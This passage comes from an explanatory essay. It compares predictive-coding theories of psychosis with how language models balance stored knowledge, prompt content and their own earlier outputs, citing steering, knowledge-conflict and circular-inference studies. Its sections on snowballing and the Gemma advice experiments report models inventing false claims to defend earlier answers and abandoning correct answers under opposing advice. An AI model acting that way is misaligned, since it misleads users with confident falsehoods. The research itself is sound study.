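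The shortcut has a weakness similar to the usual mistake about the medical test. The shortcut reflects how well a conclusion would explain the input but not how likely the conclusion was beforehand, so the slower cycle has to correct for that. Harding and colleagues give the example of a bread knife in a kitchen drawer, which signals danger in a horror film but not in a friend's house. A person might apply the horror-film mapping in the friend's kitchen. Normally, the knowledge that friends' knives are harmless would correct the mistake at once. If that prior has become imprecise, the person keeps believing that the knife signals danger, and the belief forms as quickly and feels as certain as a habitual response.

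A language model produces each token in a single pass through a learned mapping from text to the next token, which is more like the shortcut than the cycle. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the later steps might do part of what the slower cycle does, but only if they test the first guess rather than just elaborate on it.

Harding and colleagues describe their proposal as preliminary, and they have not simulated a delusion with it. It gives a plausible account of how a person could suddenly form a false idea and keep it after the first correction, but it explains less about why the idea would last through many more. The woman who brought flakes of her skin to the clinic kept her belief despite normal test results and reassurance, which probably takes more than a bad first guess and a weak prior to explain.

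## How language models weigh stored knowledge against the prompt

When a prompt contradicts something a language model learned in training, the stored knowledge acts roughly as a prior and the prompt as evidence. For the comparison with psychosis to be useful, well-known facts should be harder to overturn than obscure ones, credible documents should have more effect than absurd ones, and irrelevant text should have no effect. Something inside the model should also set the weight of each source, as precision does in predictive coding.

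### The capital of France, layer by layer

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" The answer stored in the model's weights is Paris, but the prompt supplies London. Each layer of the model has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Many researchers think the feed-forward blocks hold much of what a model has learned about the world.

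Recall probably begins at the word "France". Based on work with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) hypothesizes that feed-forward blocks retrieve facts about a name once the model has read enough tokens to identify it, and that attention heads then pass these facts to later tokens. Other attention heads can meanwhile copy "London" from the prompt's first sentence.

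When a model's stored answer conflicts with the one in the prompt, both reach the last token of the prompt, where the model computes the next word. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) scored every attention head on how much it contributed to each answer. It called the top 5% for the stored answer memory heads and the top 5% for the prompt's answer context heads, and concluded that the conflict arises where these heads contribute different answers. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) disputes such a clean division. According to *Memory vs. Context?*, the 2025 paper found that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, so altering a single head may not steer a model reliably.

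Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for the step that determines which of the two answers the model gives. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, to follow an instruction placed before the question, either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". The trained model answered "Paris" when told to ignore the context and "London" when told to listen to it. They then patched the attention outputs at the last token from one run into the other. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to reverse the answer.

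Those layers probably carried the choice of source, because "London" did not become probable until after layer 24. The researchers also tried replacing one stored capital with another and one false capital with another, but neither swap worked well unless it included layer 24. They suggest that layer 24 reads the earlier choice and loads the matching city. Other models also settle on an answer late. In *Memory vs. Context?*, the probabilities of the two answers, read out after each layer, separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

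A listener can estimate a loudness between what they expect and what they hear, but a language model choosing between Paris and London has no intermediate answer to give. The balance between its stored knowledge and the prompt has to appear in the probabilities of the two answers, or in how often the model follows each source over many questions.

### How often the prompt wins

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two early measurements that seemed to contradict each other. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct names in passages with wrong ones, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models adopted it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence, since a passage with one name changed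 still contains details that fit the original name. Du and colleagues found in 2024 that assertive wording made models follow the context more often in controlled tests, but a later study found almost no such relationship in real documents.

Jeripity Venkata then gave five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. A third of the questions concerned obscure subjects and a third well-known ones, judged by Wikipedia page views. Each prompt began with one sentence that stated a wrong answer as fact. In a second test, on 100 questions, the prompt included an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

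| Model | No instruction, obscure | No instruction, well known | Told to use own knowledge, obscure | Told to use own knowledge, well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 99 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 99 | 12 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 97 | 12 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 | 94 | 76 | 39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 72 | 56 | 27 |

Without an instruction to use their stored answers, the models nearly always adopted an unsourced assertion, and only Llama clearly resisted it more on well-known subjects. The instruction brought back many of the stored answers, so these were still available. With it, every model resisted more on well-known subjects, as expected, though each percentage behind this result comes from only 33 or 34 questions. Most of the models showed a similar pattern without the instruction when the conversation already contained their own answer.

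In the first two columns, the models almost always followed the false sentence, partly because they often had little knowledge to set against it. With no document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. Jeripity Venkata had expected the models to hold on to their wrong answers most firmly, because they would be overconfident in them. But when the prompt reminded Llama of its original answer, it followed the false sentence in 83% of cases where that answer had been wrong and in 57% where it had been right. The other models showed no significant difference. These results give no sign that false beliefs resist evidence more than true ones do.

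Augenstein reports that models were least open to persuasion about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance better than its popularity did. A sound reasoner should do the opposite, since a new document that contradicts a stored answer is more likely to be right about this year's prime minister than about the capital of France. One possible reason for the resistance is that the training text contained several answers, but that should weaken the model's prior. Jeripity Venkata found no effect of how often Wikidata editors had revised a subject's entry, although the questions in that test mostly concerned facts that do not change.

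Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, varied how believable a passage was when it contradicted what a model had learned. For example, if a model attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact, a plausible passage might attribute them to Mars's gravity, and an absurd one to a dance party. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge alone. It was right 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with what it had learned, 33.7% when the passage offered a plausible alternative, and 71.8% when the alternative was absurd. The model gave more weight to the plausible passages than to the absurd ones, although its instructions were to use neither. When told to rely only on the passage, it also did worse if the passage contradicted its stored knowledge.

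GPT-5.5 followed a similar instruction far better in Jeripity Venkata's test. But it is a newer model and had to ignore a single sentence rather than a whole passage, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

Models fall far short of the requirement that irrelevant text should have no effect. *Memory vs. Context?* reports tests on 31 models with prompts like the one about France. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. In some other models, similar filler lowered that share by up to 39 percentage points. Changing the question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" could alter how often a model gave its stored answer by up to 95 points.

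Larger models generally kept their stored answers more often, and 17 of the 31 models clearly did so more often for frequently mentioned countries. But the largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such effect, perhaps because it had learned even rare facts thoroughly from its much larger training set. A model therefore has no single, stable weight for memory that an experimenter could measure with one style of prompt.

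### A direction that shifts the balance

Something inside the model might still set the weight on each occasion. Minder and colleagues looked for it by training a single direction $u$, of length 1, in the activations after layer 16 of their Llama model. They then removed whatever component the activation $h$ at the last token had along that direction and replaced it with a fixed amount $c$:

$$\tilde h = h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

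The researchers also removed the written instruction, so that only $c$ determined which source the model should use. With $c = 6$ the model should answer "London", and with $c = -6$ it should answer "Paris". They counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer at both settings. It got 83% of questions right, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. With the same direction, the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had no training on this task, scored 73%. The method failed completely in the version without chat training unless the prompt included examples.

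The researchers found similar directions in two other model families, Gemma and Mistral. *REAL* (2025) used a different method to find layers for this kind of steering in the related Llama3-8B. The method selected layer 5 and layers 11 to 16, which overlap with the layers the researchers chose.

This direction is the closest thing to a precision setting that researchers have found in a language model. But they found it by contrasting two instructions, so it represents which source the model should use, not how reliable that source is. A true precision setting would change by itself when a passage came from a careless author, and the experiment did not test whether this direction does. The direction also controlled the model better when the model could copy the answer straight from the prompt than when it had to work the answer out.

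In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a direction generalises. They ran each question with and without a contradictory passage, and took the difference between the average activations. In four models, adding or subtracting this difference shifted answers towards memory or towards the prompt. On one dataset, steering towards memory raised Gemma-2-9B's share of stored answers from 33% to 81%. A direction learned on that dataset also worked on some others. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised stored answers from 16% to 84% on the ParaConflict dataset, but only from 36% to 39% on CounterFact. Steering towards the prompt improved performance on tasks with retrieved documents, long conversations and explicit rules, although many gains were only a point or two.

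Two of their controls suggest that the direction does more than weigh conflicting sources. When the researchers derived it from irrelevant passages, it still raised the share of stored answers on ParaConflict from 16% to 74%, compared with 87% for the version derived from contradictory passages. Much of the direction may therefore represent the presence of any text before the question. Steering towards memory also reduced accuracy when there were no conflicting sources. On questions that a model had answered perfectly without a passage, accuracy fell to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Increasing only the weight of memory should not have changed those answers.

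Their results also allow a rough test of whether the direction changes the weight given to the evidence or adds a fixed bias, and they fit neither description well. The researchers strengthened the contrary evidence in steps. Steering towards memory raised the share of stored answers from Llama from 34% to 57% at the weakest level and from 17% to 48% at the strongest, increases of about 0.95 and 1.5 in log odds. A fixed bias would add the same amount at every level, whereas reducing the weight of the evidence would have a larger effect when the evidence was stronger, as happened here. But steering towards the prompt should then also have a larger effect at higher levels, and its effect almost disappeared. These figures are averages over many questions in one model.

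Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, argue that a single direction cannot be enough, because memory and context often agree or each supply part of an answer, and one number cannot show how much each contributed. They fitted two perpendicular directions, one for memory and one for context, which captured these cases much better in three models. If further work showed that each direction tracks the reliability of its source, researchers could in principle also use the two to distinguish a strong prior from poor evidence, which many perception experiments cannot do.

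### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, took the comparison with Bayes' rule further by fitting an equation to a model's behaviour. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say certain statements, some typical of a narcissist, for example. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 examples of an assistant answering as a narcissist would. They also steered the model towards or away from that personality. Their equation for the log odds of an answer that fits the personality is

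$$\log(\text{odds}) = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the starting log odds, $m$ is the strength of the steering and $N$ is the number of examples. The researchers estimated $b$, $a$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ from the data. If $b$ is −4, $\gamma$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds without steering, because the square root of 16 is 4. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, it needs only 4 examples. Probability changes fastest near even odds, so a few more examples or slightly stronger steering can change the model's behaviour abruptly.

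The equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average behaviour across five personalities. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence and the steering as a change of prior, because steering adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. The fit supports the claim that steering adds a constant more strongly than the claim that it changes the prior, since one extra piece of evidence in every prompt would also add a constant.

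Steering also differs from overweighting a prior, because it would tip an even prior to one side, while extra weight would leave it even. To imitate a patient who overweights expectations, an intervention would have to strengthen whichever answer the model already favoured on each question. The equation also describes personalities rather than facts, covers only two possible answers, and fails when the steering is very strong. In at least one other model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

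### Is learning from a prompt Bayesian?

The equation belongs to a wider debate about in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. A theory that Bigelow and colleagues trace to Xie and colleagues in 2021 treats this as Bayesian inference. During training, a model learns many hidden concepts, such as a task, a topic or a kind of author. The prompt $x$ then changes how probable each concept $c$ is, and the model predicts its output $y$ by averaging over them:

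$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid c)\, p(c \mid x)\, dc$$

If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the concept "translate into French" becomes far more probable than the alternatives, and the model translates the fourth word. According to the theory, a few examples can be enough because the model only has to recognise a task it has already learned.

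The evidence on whether in-context learning is Bayesian is mixed, according to He and colleagues. In 2024, Falck and colleagues rejected that hypothesis. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues reported that models could update in a Bayesian way when they saw many coin flips, even if they started with a biased prior. Studies with realistic language have produced more negative results. For instance, models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt, which should make no difference if the examples are independent.

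These findings do not necessarily conflict. Coin flips are independent, and it is clear how strongly each one supports a given bias. It is rarely clear how strongly a document supports a claim, and two documents may repeat the same source. Even in the simple personality experiments, the equation needed the exponent $1-\alpha$, which makes each further example count for less. If the examples were independent and equally informative, their effect should have grown in proportion to $N$. It would be sensible to discount examples that partly repeat each other, but the researchers fitted the size of the discount to the data and did not derive it from the examples.

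The harder disagreement is over whether a model's Bayesian inferences would be about the world or about the text. Models are trained to predict text, and a prompt that states that the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital resembles a reading exercise, where the answer is usually in the passage. "London" can therefore be an excellent prediction even if the model's stored knowledge of France hasn't changed. The words "Of course" contain no information about geography, but they may indicate what kind of text the prompt is. On this view, some of the strange effects of wording come from sound inferences about the document.

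This defence makes the theory difficult to test. If any feature of a prompt can count as evidence for some hidden concept, almost any response can be called Bayesian after the fact. Predictions such as the exact number of examples needed to change an answer are more informative because they can turn out to be wrong. The evidence so far supports Bayes' rule as a good approximation to the average behaviour of some models in simple tasks, but it does not support the assumption that a model has a sound procedure for weighing documents and that confabulation is a departure from it.

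### Errors with and without evidence in the prompt

An overweighted prior could explain why a model repeats a stored falsehood when its prompt contains good evidence against it. The clearest case comes from *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models that accept images on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The models almost never reported the number correctly. To find out whether they had lost the information, the researchers trained a separate program on ordinary photographs to redraw images from a model's final-layer activations. The redrawn animals had the unusual number of legs in 93% to 98% of cases. Since the activations still contained the evidence, this suggests that the models gave too much weight to what animals normally look like, rather than that their evidence was poor. However, the information may have been present in a form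 that the model could not use to answer.

For text, the best evidence comes from steering. Islam and colleagues regenerated 450 responses to prompts that included source material and had another language model judge them. Without steering, 243 contained hallucinations. Reducing the memory component lowered the number to 202, and also increasing the context component lowered it to 193. Relying too much on memory therefore seems to cause some of these errors, but about four fifths remained with both changes.

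An overweighted prior explains much less when the prompt contains no evidence. The model then has only its stored knowledge, and giving that more weight has the same effect as lowering the temperature, which makes the most probable answer even more probable. This could make a false answer more confident and more consistent, but it could not make a false answer the most probable one. The falsehood has to come from what the weights contain or lack. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examines one source, contradictory information in the training data. Another source is missing knowledge. In the tests on 31 models, the smaller ones could not name the author of a single book even when the prompt contained no contrary statement. When such a model invents an author, it has no correct answer for an overweighted prior to override.

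A model can also state a falsehood because it gives the prompt too much weight, which is closer to the weak-prior account of psychosis. This was by far the more common result in the 2026 tests of five models. Unless told otherwise, the models repeated almost any false sentence in the prompt.

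## Counting the same evidence more than once

Precision determines how much a piece of information counts. Information can also gain influence by being counted more than once, as when somebody hears about one test result twice and takes it for two results. Jardri and Denève (2013), in *Circular inferences in schizophrenia*, proposed that the brain does something similar in schizophrenia, and called it circular inference. Language models could make the same mistake, since everything a model writes becomes part of the text it reads next.

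### Echoes in the cortex

Most of the brain's long-range connections are excitatory, meaning activity in one region raises activity in the regions it reaches. These connections run up and down the hierarchy, so they form loops. *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* (Jardri, Duverne and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways these loops can corrupt a conclusion.

Suppose again that a listener in a subway station expects a friend to call. The expectation excites the lower level that processes speech sounds, and that level sends its activity back up. Nothing marks this activity as a result of the expectation, so the higher level counts it as evidence from the ears. This is a descending loop, in which a prior returns as evidence and the listener hears what they expect. In an ascending loop, a faint sound strengthens the higher level's guess that the friend is calling.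 The guess travels back down and is combined with the same sound, as if the guess were an independent reason to expect that sound.

Inhibition normally cancels these echoes. If an incoming signal is predictable from what a region has just sent out, it carries no information, and inhibitory cells suppress it. When inhibition is too weak relative to excitation, part of the echo survives and circulates again. Jardri and Denève demonstrated this in simulated networks. In predictive coding, by contrast, predictions inhibit the lower levels that send up errors. If that inhibition failed, the brain's estimates would be biased, but no evidence would be counted twice.

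Counting the same grounds even two or three times raises confidence a lot. If someone who is 70% confident counts their grounds twice, their confidence rises to 84%, as it did for the listener who gave a 70% expectation double weight. If they count them three times, it rises to 93%.

In this simple arithmetic, counting evidence twice is the same as doubling its weight. To show that a brain has loops rather than badly chosen weights, an experimenter therefore has to find an effect that only loops would produce.

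### Fish from two lakes

Jardri and colleagues looked for this repeated counting with a variant of the beads task, in which participants see beads drawn from one of two jars and work out which jar they came from. People with psychotic symptoms tend to decide after fewer beads, which is called jumping to conclusions. In the new version, the Fisher task, a man has caught a red fish in one of two lakes. Participants first saw two baskets for one second, and the baskets' relative sizes showed how much the fisherman liked each lake. The lakes then replaced the baskets, each with 50 red and black fish. The percentages of red fish in the two lakes added up to 100, for example 80% and 20%. Participants judged which lake the caught fish came from by clicking on a curved scale that ran from certainty about the left lake to certainty about the right.

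The baskets supply a prior and the fish supply evidence, and the experimenters controlled both. Each of the 25 patients with schizophrenia and 25 matched healthy people completed 240 trials. The researchers then fitted three models. Let $L_p$ be the log odds that the baskets give for the right lake, $L_s$ the log odds from the fish, and $L_c$ the log odds that the participant reports. The simple model is Bayes' rule:

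$$L_c = L_p + L_s$$

In the weighted model, participants may distrust either source:

$$L_c = F(L_p, w_p) + F(L_s, w_s), \qquad F(L,w) = \ln\frac{w e^{L} + 1 - w}{(1-w)e^{L} + w}$$

The weight $w$ is the probability that the source points to the right lake. At $w = 1$ the participant trusts it fully and $F$ returns $L$ unchanged. At $w = 0.5$ the source has no influence. Between these values, $F$ levels off, so a source with a weight of 0.8 can never by itself make a participant more than 80% confident in a lake, however strongly the baskets or the fish favor it.

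The circular model adds an echo $I$ to both sources:

$$I = F(\alpha_p L_p, w_p) + F(\alpha_s L_s, w_s)$$

$$L_c = F(L_p + I,\, w_p) + F(L_s + I,\, w_s)$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the strength of the descending loops, which repeat the prior, and $\alpha_s$ is the strength of the ascending loops, which repeat the evidence. When both are zero, this is the weighted model. With full trust, equal baskets and $\alpha_s = 1$, fish that support one lake at 70% produce 93% confidence, because the evidence is counted three times, once directly and once as a repetition in each of the two terms.

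The circular model makes two predictions that the weighted model cannot. First, near the middle of the scale, a change in the evidence can move the answer by more than the evidence justifies. Second, the effect of the fish depends on the baskets. With weights of 0.9 and two echoes of each source, a lake that is 60% red adds 1.31 to the log odds if the baskets are equal, but only 0.63 if they already favour that lake by 8 to 2. Bayes' rule would add 0.41 in both cases. The effect is smaller in the second case because the echo has pushed both terms towards their maximum values.

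Both patterns appeared, most clearly in the patients. The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which is lower, and therefore better, for models that fit the data closely with few parameters. Across all participants, it was 1,220 for the circular model, 5,293 for the weighted model and 8,464 for the simple one. The circular model also fitted the healthy participants better than the weighted one did, though by a much smaller margin (−4,730 against −4,313).

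Patients were more confident overall. According to the fitted model, they had much stronger ascending loops than the healthy participants and gave the baskets less weight, while the descending loops did not differ between the groups (p = 0.99). The lower weight on the baskets may reflect poorer memory, since participants had to remember them, and working memory correlated with this weight but not with the strength of the loops. Some patients had such strong ascending loops that when the fish gave no information, they answered at one extreme of the scale or the other, apparently at random. In the model, a small amount of noise is enough to cause this. However, participants without such loops would produce the same pattern if they used only the two ends of the scale.

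The severity of symptoms tracked the loops as follows.

| Symptoms | Ascending loops | Descending loops |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotic symptoms overall | r = 0.45 | No reported link |
| Delusions | r = 0.61 | No reported link |
| Hallucinations | r = 0.47 | No reported link |
| Negative symptoms, such as emotional withdrawal | Not significant | r = 0.51 |
| Disorganised thinking | r = 0.46 | r = 0.48 |

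These are correlations among 25 people, and several have p-values close to 0.05. The strongest of the five associations for ascending loops was with delusions, while descending loops were associated with withdrawal and poor rapport. This is surprising because descending loops make people see what they expect, so they would seem likely to cause hallucinations. Jardri and colleagues concluded that psychotic symptoms come from overcounting sensory evidence, not from dominant priors. This conflicts with the tone experiments of Powers and colleagues.

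### What later studies kept and what they lost

*Taking others into account* (2021), which used a social version of the beads task, is the closest thing to a replication in patients. In the study, 35 patients and 40 healthy people guessed the colour of the next marble from a jar. They saw their own sample from the jar and the guesses of four other people, who had seen samples of their own and said how confident they were. A circular model again described the answers best. Patients overcounted what they had seen themselves and gave too little weight to what the others said. Differences in intelligence, working memory or medication did not easily explain this. But overcounting direct experience was associated with most negative symptoms as well as most psychotic ones, so the study did not reproduce the 2017 finding of a different kind of loop for each kind of symptom.

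Angeletos Chrysaitis, Jardri and colleagues (2021), in *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits*, ran the Fisher task online with 176 people, 21 of whom reported a diagnosis of autism. Researchers have linked autism, like schizophrenia, to weak inhibition, so the theory seemed to predict stronger loops. There was no sign of them. Nor did the loops track delusional ideas in this mostly healthy sample, where the data favoured no correlation with ascending loops by about 10 to 1. (Only eight participants scored above the average for people with clinical delusions, so the test says little about illness.)

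Their comparison of models is more damaging to the idea of loops. The best model was a variant in which each source echoes separately and the two never mix:

$$L_c = F(L_p + F(\alpha_p L_p, w_p),\, w_p) + F(L_s + F(\alpha_s L_s, w_s),\, w_s)$$

In this version, the effect of the fish no longer depends on the baskets. The model still exaggerates the response to each source, but a weight above 1 would do the same. When Angeletos Chrysaitis and colleagues reanalyzed the 2017 data, the original model, which includes interference, did better than the new variant mainly among the patients. The two models did about equally well among the healthy participants. The specific evidence for circulating signals therefore comes largely from 25 people with schizophrenia.

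The strength of the loops is also hard to measure. When the researchers simulated participants with known settings and tried to recover those settings from the answers, they recovered the weights with correlations above 0.9, but the strength of the loops only moderately well, at 0.54 to 0.71. A general habit of favouring recent information would also look like overcounted evidence, because the baskets come first and the lakes stay on the screen.

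*Functional connectivity and glutamate levels of the medial prefrontal cortex in schizotypy* (2023) gave the Fisher task to 18 people with many psychosis-like traits and 18 with few. Overcounting of evidence was associated with levels of glutamate, an excitatory neurotransmitter, in the front of the brain, as a theory about excess excitation would predict. But Tarasi and Romei (2026), in *Predictive Inference Alterations in Psychosis Proneness Show Task‐Dependent Signatures*, tested 142 healthy adults on two visual tasks and found that people with more psychosis-like experiences gave less weight to what they saw and more to cues about what to expect, the reverse of the 2017 pattern. Perception and deliberate reasoning may differ in this respect.

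Visual illusions provide an independent check, since ascending loops should help people resist illusions that depend on prior knowledge. In *What visual illusions teach us about schizophrenia*, Notredame, Pins and colleagues (2014) found that patients were less susceptible to illusions in most of the studies they reviewed, though in one study patients were more susceptible to one illusion, less to another and no different on two more. Jardri and colleagues predicted in 2017 that patients with mainly negative symptoms, and so with stronger descending loops, would be at least as susceptible as healthy people. Two studies in the 2014 review suggest otherwise, because patients with more severe negative symptoms were less affected by the surroundings of what they were looking at.

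Some circularity seems to be normal. *A functional theory of bistable perception based on dynamical circular inference* treats a small amount of it, especially in descending loops, as common in human brains. Double counting alone would therefore not be enough to liken a language model to a psychiatric patient.

### A guess that turns into evidence

A language model has no loops within a single pass. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A loop forms only when the software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

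In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind explain why this can go wrong. They imagine a prize in one of two boxes and a frog in the other. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program watches many rounds without seeing what the expert knows, and correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that the opened box always holds the prize. The program then takes the expert's place and picks box 1 at random. Because the box the expert opened always held the prize, the program is certain that box 1 holds it, when the correct probability is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

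The mistake is to treat an action as an observation. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize, $a$ the box opened and $o$ what is inside. Someone watching an expert should reason that

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

where the middle factor is what the expert's choice reveals about the location. If the program made the choice itself, without knowing the location, its choice reveals nothing and the factor has to go:

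$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action that the reasoner has taken rather than one it has observed. The program can still learn from what is in the box, but not from the fact that it opened the box.

The parallel with text is close. If an encyclopaedia says a town was founded in 1842, that is good evidence for the date, because the author probably looked it up. A model trained on such books learns that the rest of the article will agree with the date. When the model writes "1842" after assigning about equal probability to several years, nobody has looked the date up, but the text that follows will still tend to agree with it. Ortega and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an imagined restaurant chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and goes back to cheeseburgers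 as soon as the customer asks again.

The problem disappears if the program can see everything the expert saw, because the choice then adds no information. By the same reasoning, a model that answers from a document in its prompt should run less risk than one that answers from a vague memory. Ortega and colleagues also showed that a system can learn to treat its own actions correctly if the training signal distinguishes them from observations.

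They compare this remedy with a mechanism in the brain. When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to the senses, which can then discount the sensations the movement causes. This may be why people cannot tickle themselves. The predictive coding studies found that patients with psychosis dampen such sensations less than other people do.

In both a self-delusion and a descending loop, a reasoner's own output returns as evidence, but the arithmetic is different. A descending loop that repeats a 50% prior leaves it at 50%. The program with the boxes also started at 50%, but it ended at 100% because it read back a single choice drawn from its probabilities, and that choice carried no information about how uncertain they were. This kind of loop can therefore create a conviction from a random choice between equally likely options, whereas a loop in the 2017 model needs at least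 some noise to amplify.

### Errors that follow errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with further false claims. When shown those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could identify most of the claims as false, but had made them anyway to support an answer they had already given. The paper calls this snowballing, and it resembles Henry's secondary confabulation about his children.

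Snowballing also occurs outside early chatbots and trick questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measured how much more likely an unsupported claim was after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, using long factual answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The ratio rose with model size from 1.28 to 2.85. Some topics are harder than others, which would make errors cluster even if one error didn't lead to the next. When the analysis included only answers with both kinds of claim, the ratio still rose, from 1.08 to 1.71.

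That control is only partial, because a model can be accurate about a scientist's early career and inaccurate about her later career, and its errors will then cluster. The ratio would also rise if larger models made fewer errors after a supported claim, so the increase does not mean that they make more errors overall. Experiments that change only the earlier text show cause and effect more clearly.

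*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to learned associations between pieces of text, so it may not involve anything like weighing evidence. A mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more probable, and a wrong answer already in the context makes similar wrong text more probable in the same way. On this account, the wrong words would have the same effect whoever wrote them, whereas on Ortega's account the model ought to discount them if they are its own.

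### Hiding a model's first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's own answer affects it and how much it matters who wrote that answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, questions with two options, such as whether the latitude of the town of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. They then asked it for a final answer in a second prompt.

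The researchers varied three things in the second prompt. They either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx", which wouldn't work with people because they remember what they have just said. Advice presented as coming from another language model agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was missing. The prompt also stated how often the adviser was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. The adviser was invented, so the researchers could choose its answer and accuracy. They used the same 2,000 questions for all 36 combinations.

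Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the first answer was visible and Gemma received no advice, it never changed its answer. Its confidence in the first answer also rose by about 21 percentage points when that answer was visible, although this gave it no new information about the town.

The researchers knew the model's starting confidence and the stated accuracy of the advice, so they could use Bayes' rule to calculate what its final confidence should have been. The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was above or below that value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

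| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Opposes | −0.300 | 0.086 |

With no advice and no visible answer, the model was almost exactly right, so the two-step procedure caused almost no error by itself. Opposing advice had far too much effect. With the first answer hidden, Gemma switched in 85.0% of such cases, and its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have, compared with 1.095 times for agreeing advice. Seeing the first answer cut the switching rate to 39.2%, but the model still overreacted to opposition by a factor of 2 after the researchers allowed for the boost. The small error in the bottom right cell is therefore misleading, because two large errors nearly cancel there.

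Gemma overreacted even to uninformative advice. On a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, yet Gemma usually followed such an adviser if its own confidence was below 77%. When the adviser was right 70% of the time, Gemma usually followed the advice if its confidence was below 96%, whereas a sound reasoner would switch only below 70%.

Three further experiments narrowed down why the model changes its answer less often when that answer is visible. The first tested whether the model was merely copying the answer. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong answer as the model's own. Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its real answer, so it was still using the question. The second tested whether text in the prompt overrides knowledge in the weights. The researchers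 invented cities, so that the model had no stored knowledge of them, and put all their latitudes in the prompt. The effect remained, with changes in 17.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden. In the third, they told the model that the visible answer came from another language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

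Simple association does not easily explain this last result, since the displayed words were the same. Self-delusion does not fit it either. In the boxes example, the program goes wrong because it treats its own choice like an expert's, whereas Gemma distinguished its own answer from another model's and gave its own more weight. A sound reasoner would give more weight to the other model's answer, which is at least some evidence, while its own answer is none. Kumaran and colleagues propose a tendency towards self-consistency, which they compare to the way people like an option more once they have chosen it. A predictor of human text might acquire this tendency without any view about latitudes, because people in conversations usually stand by what they have said.

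The boost in confidence may not be strict double counting. If a model counted its first answer twice, 90% confidence would rise to about 99%, while 50% confidence would not change. A fixed bonus for consistency would raise both. Kumaran and colleagues included the visibility of the first answer in their regression as a fixed effect. The regression predicted the model's confidence well on new general-knowledge questions and on mathematics problems, but they did not compare the fixed effect with one that grows with the starting confidence.

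Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to visible answers more than to hidden ones. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they were choosing between fixed options, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in today's models and in ordinary conversation.

### Answering the same question many times

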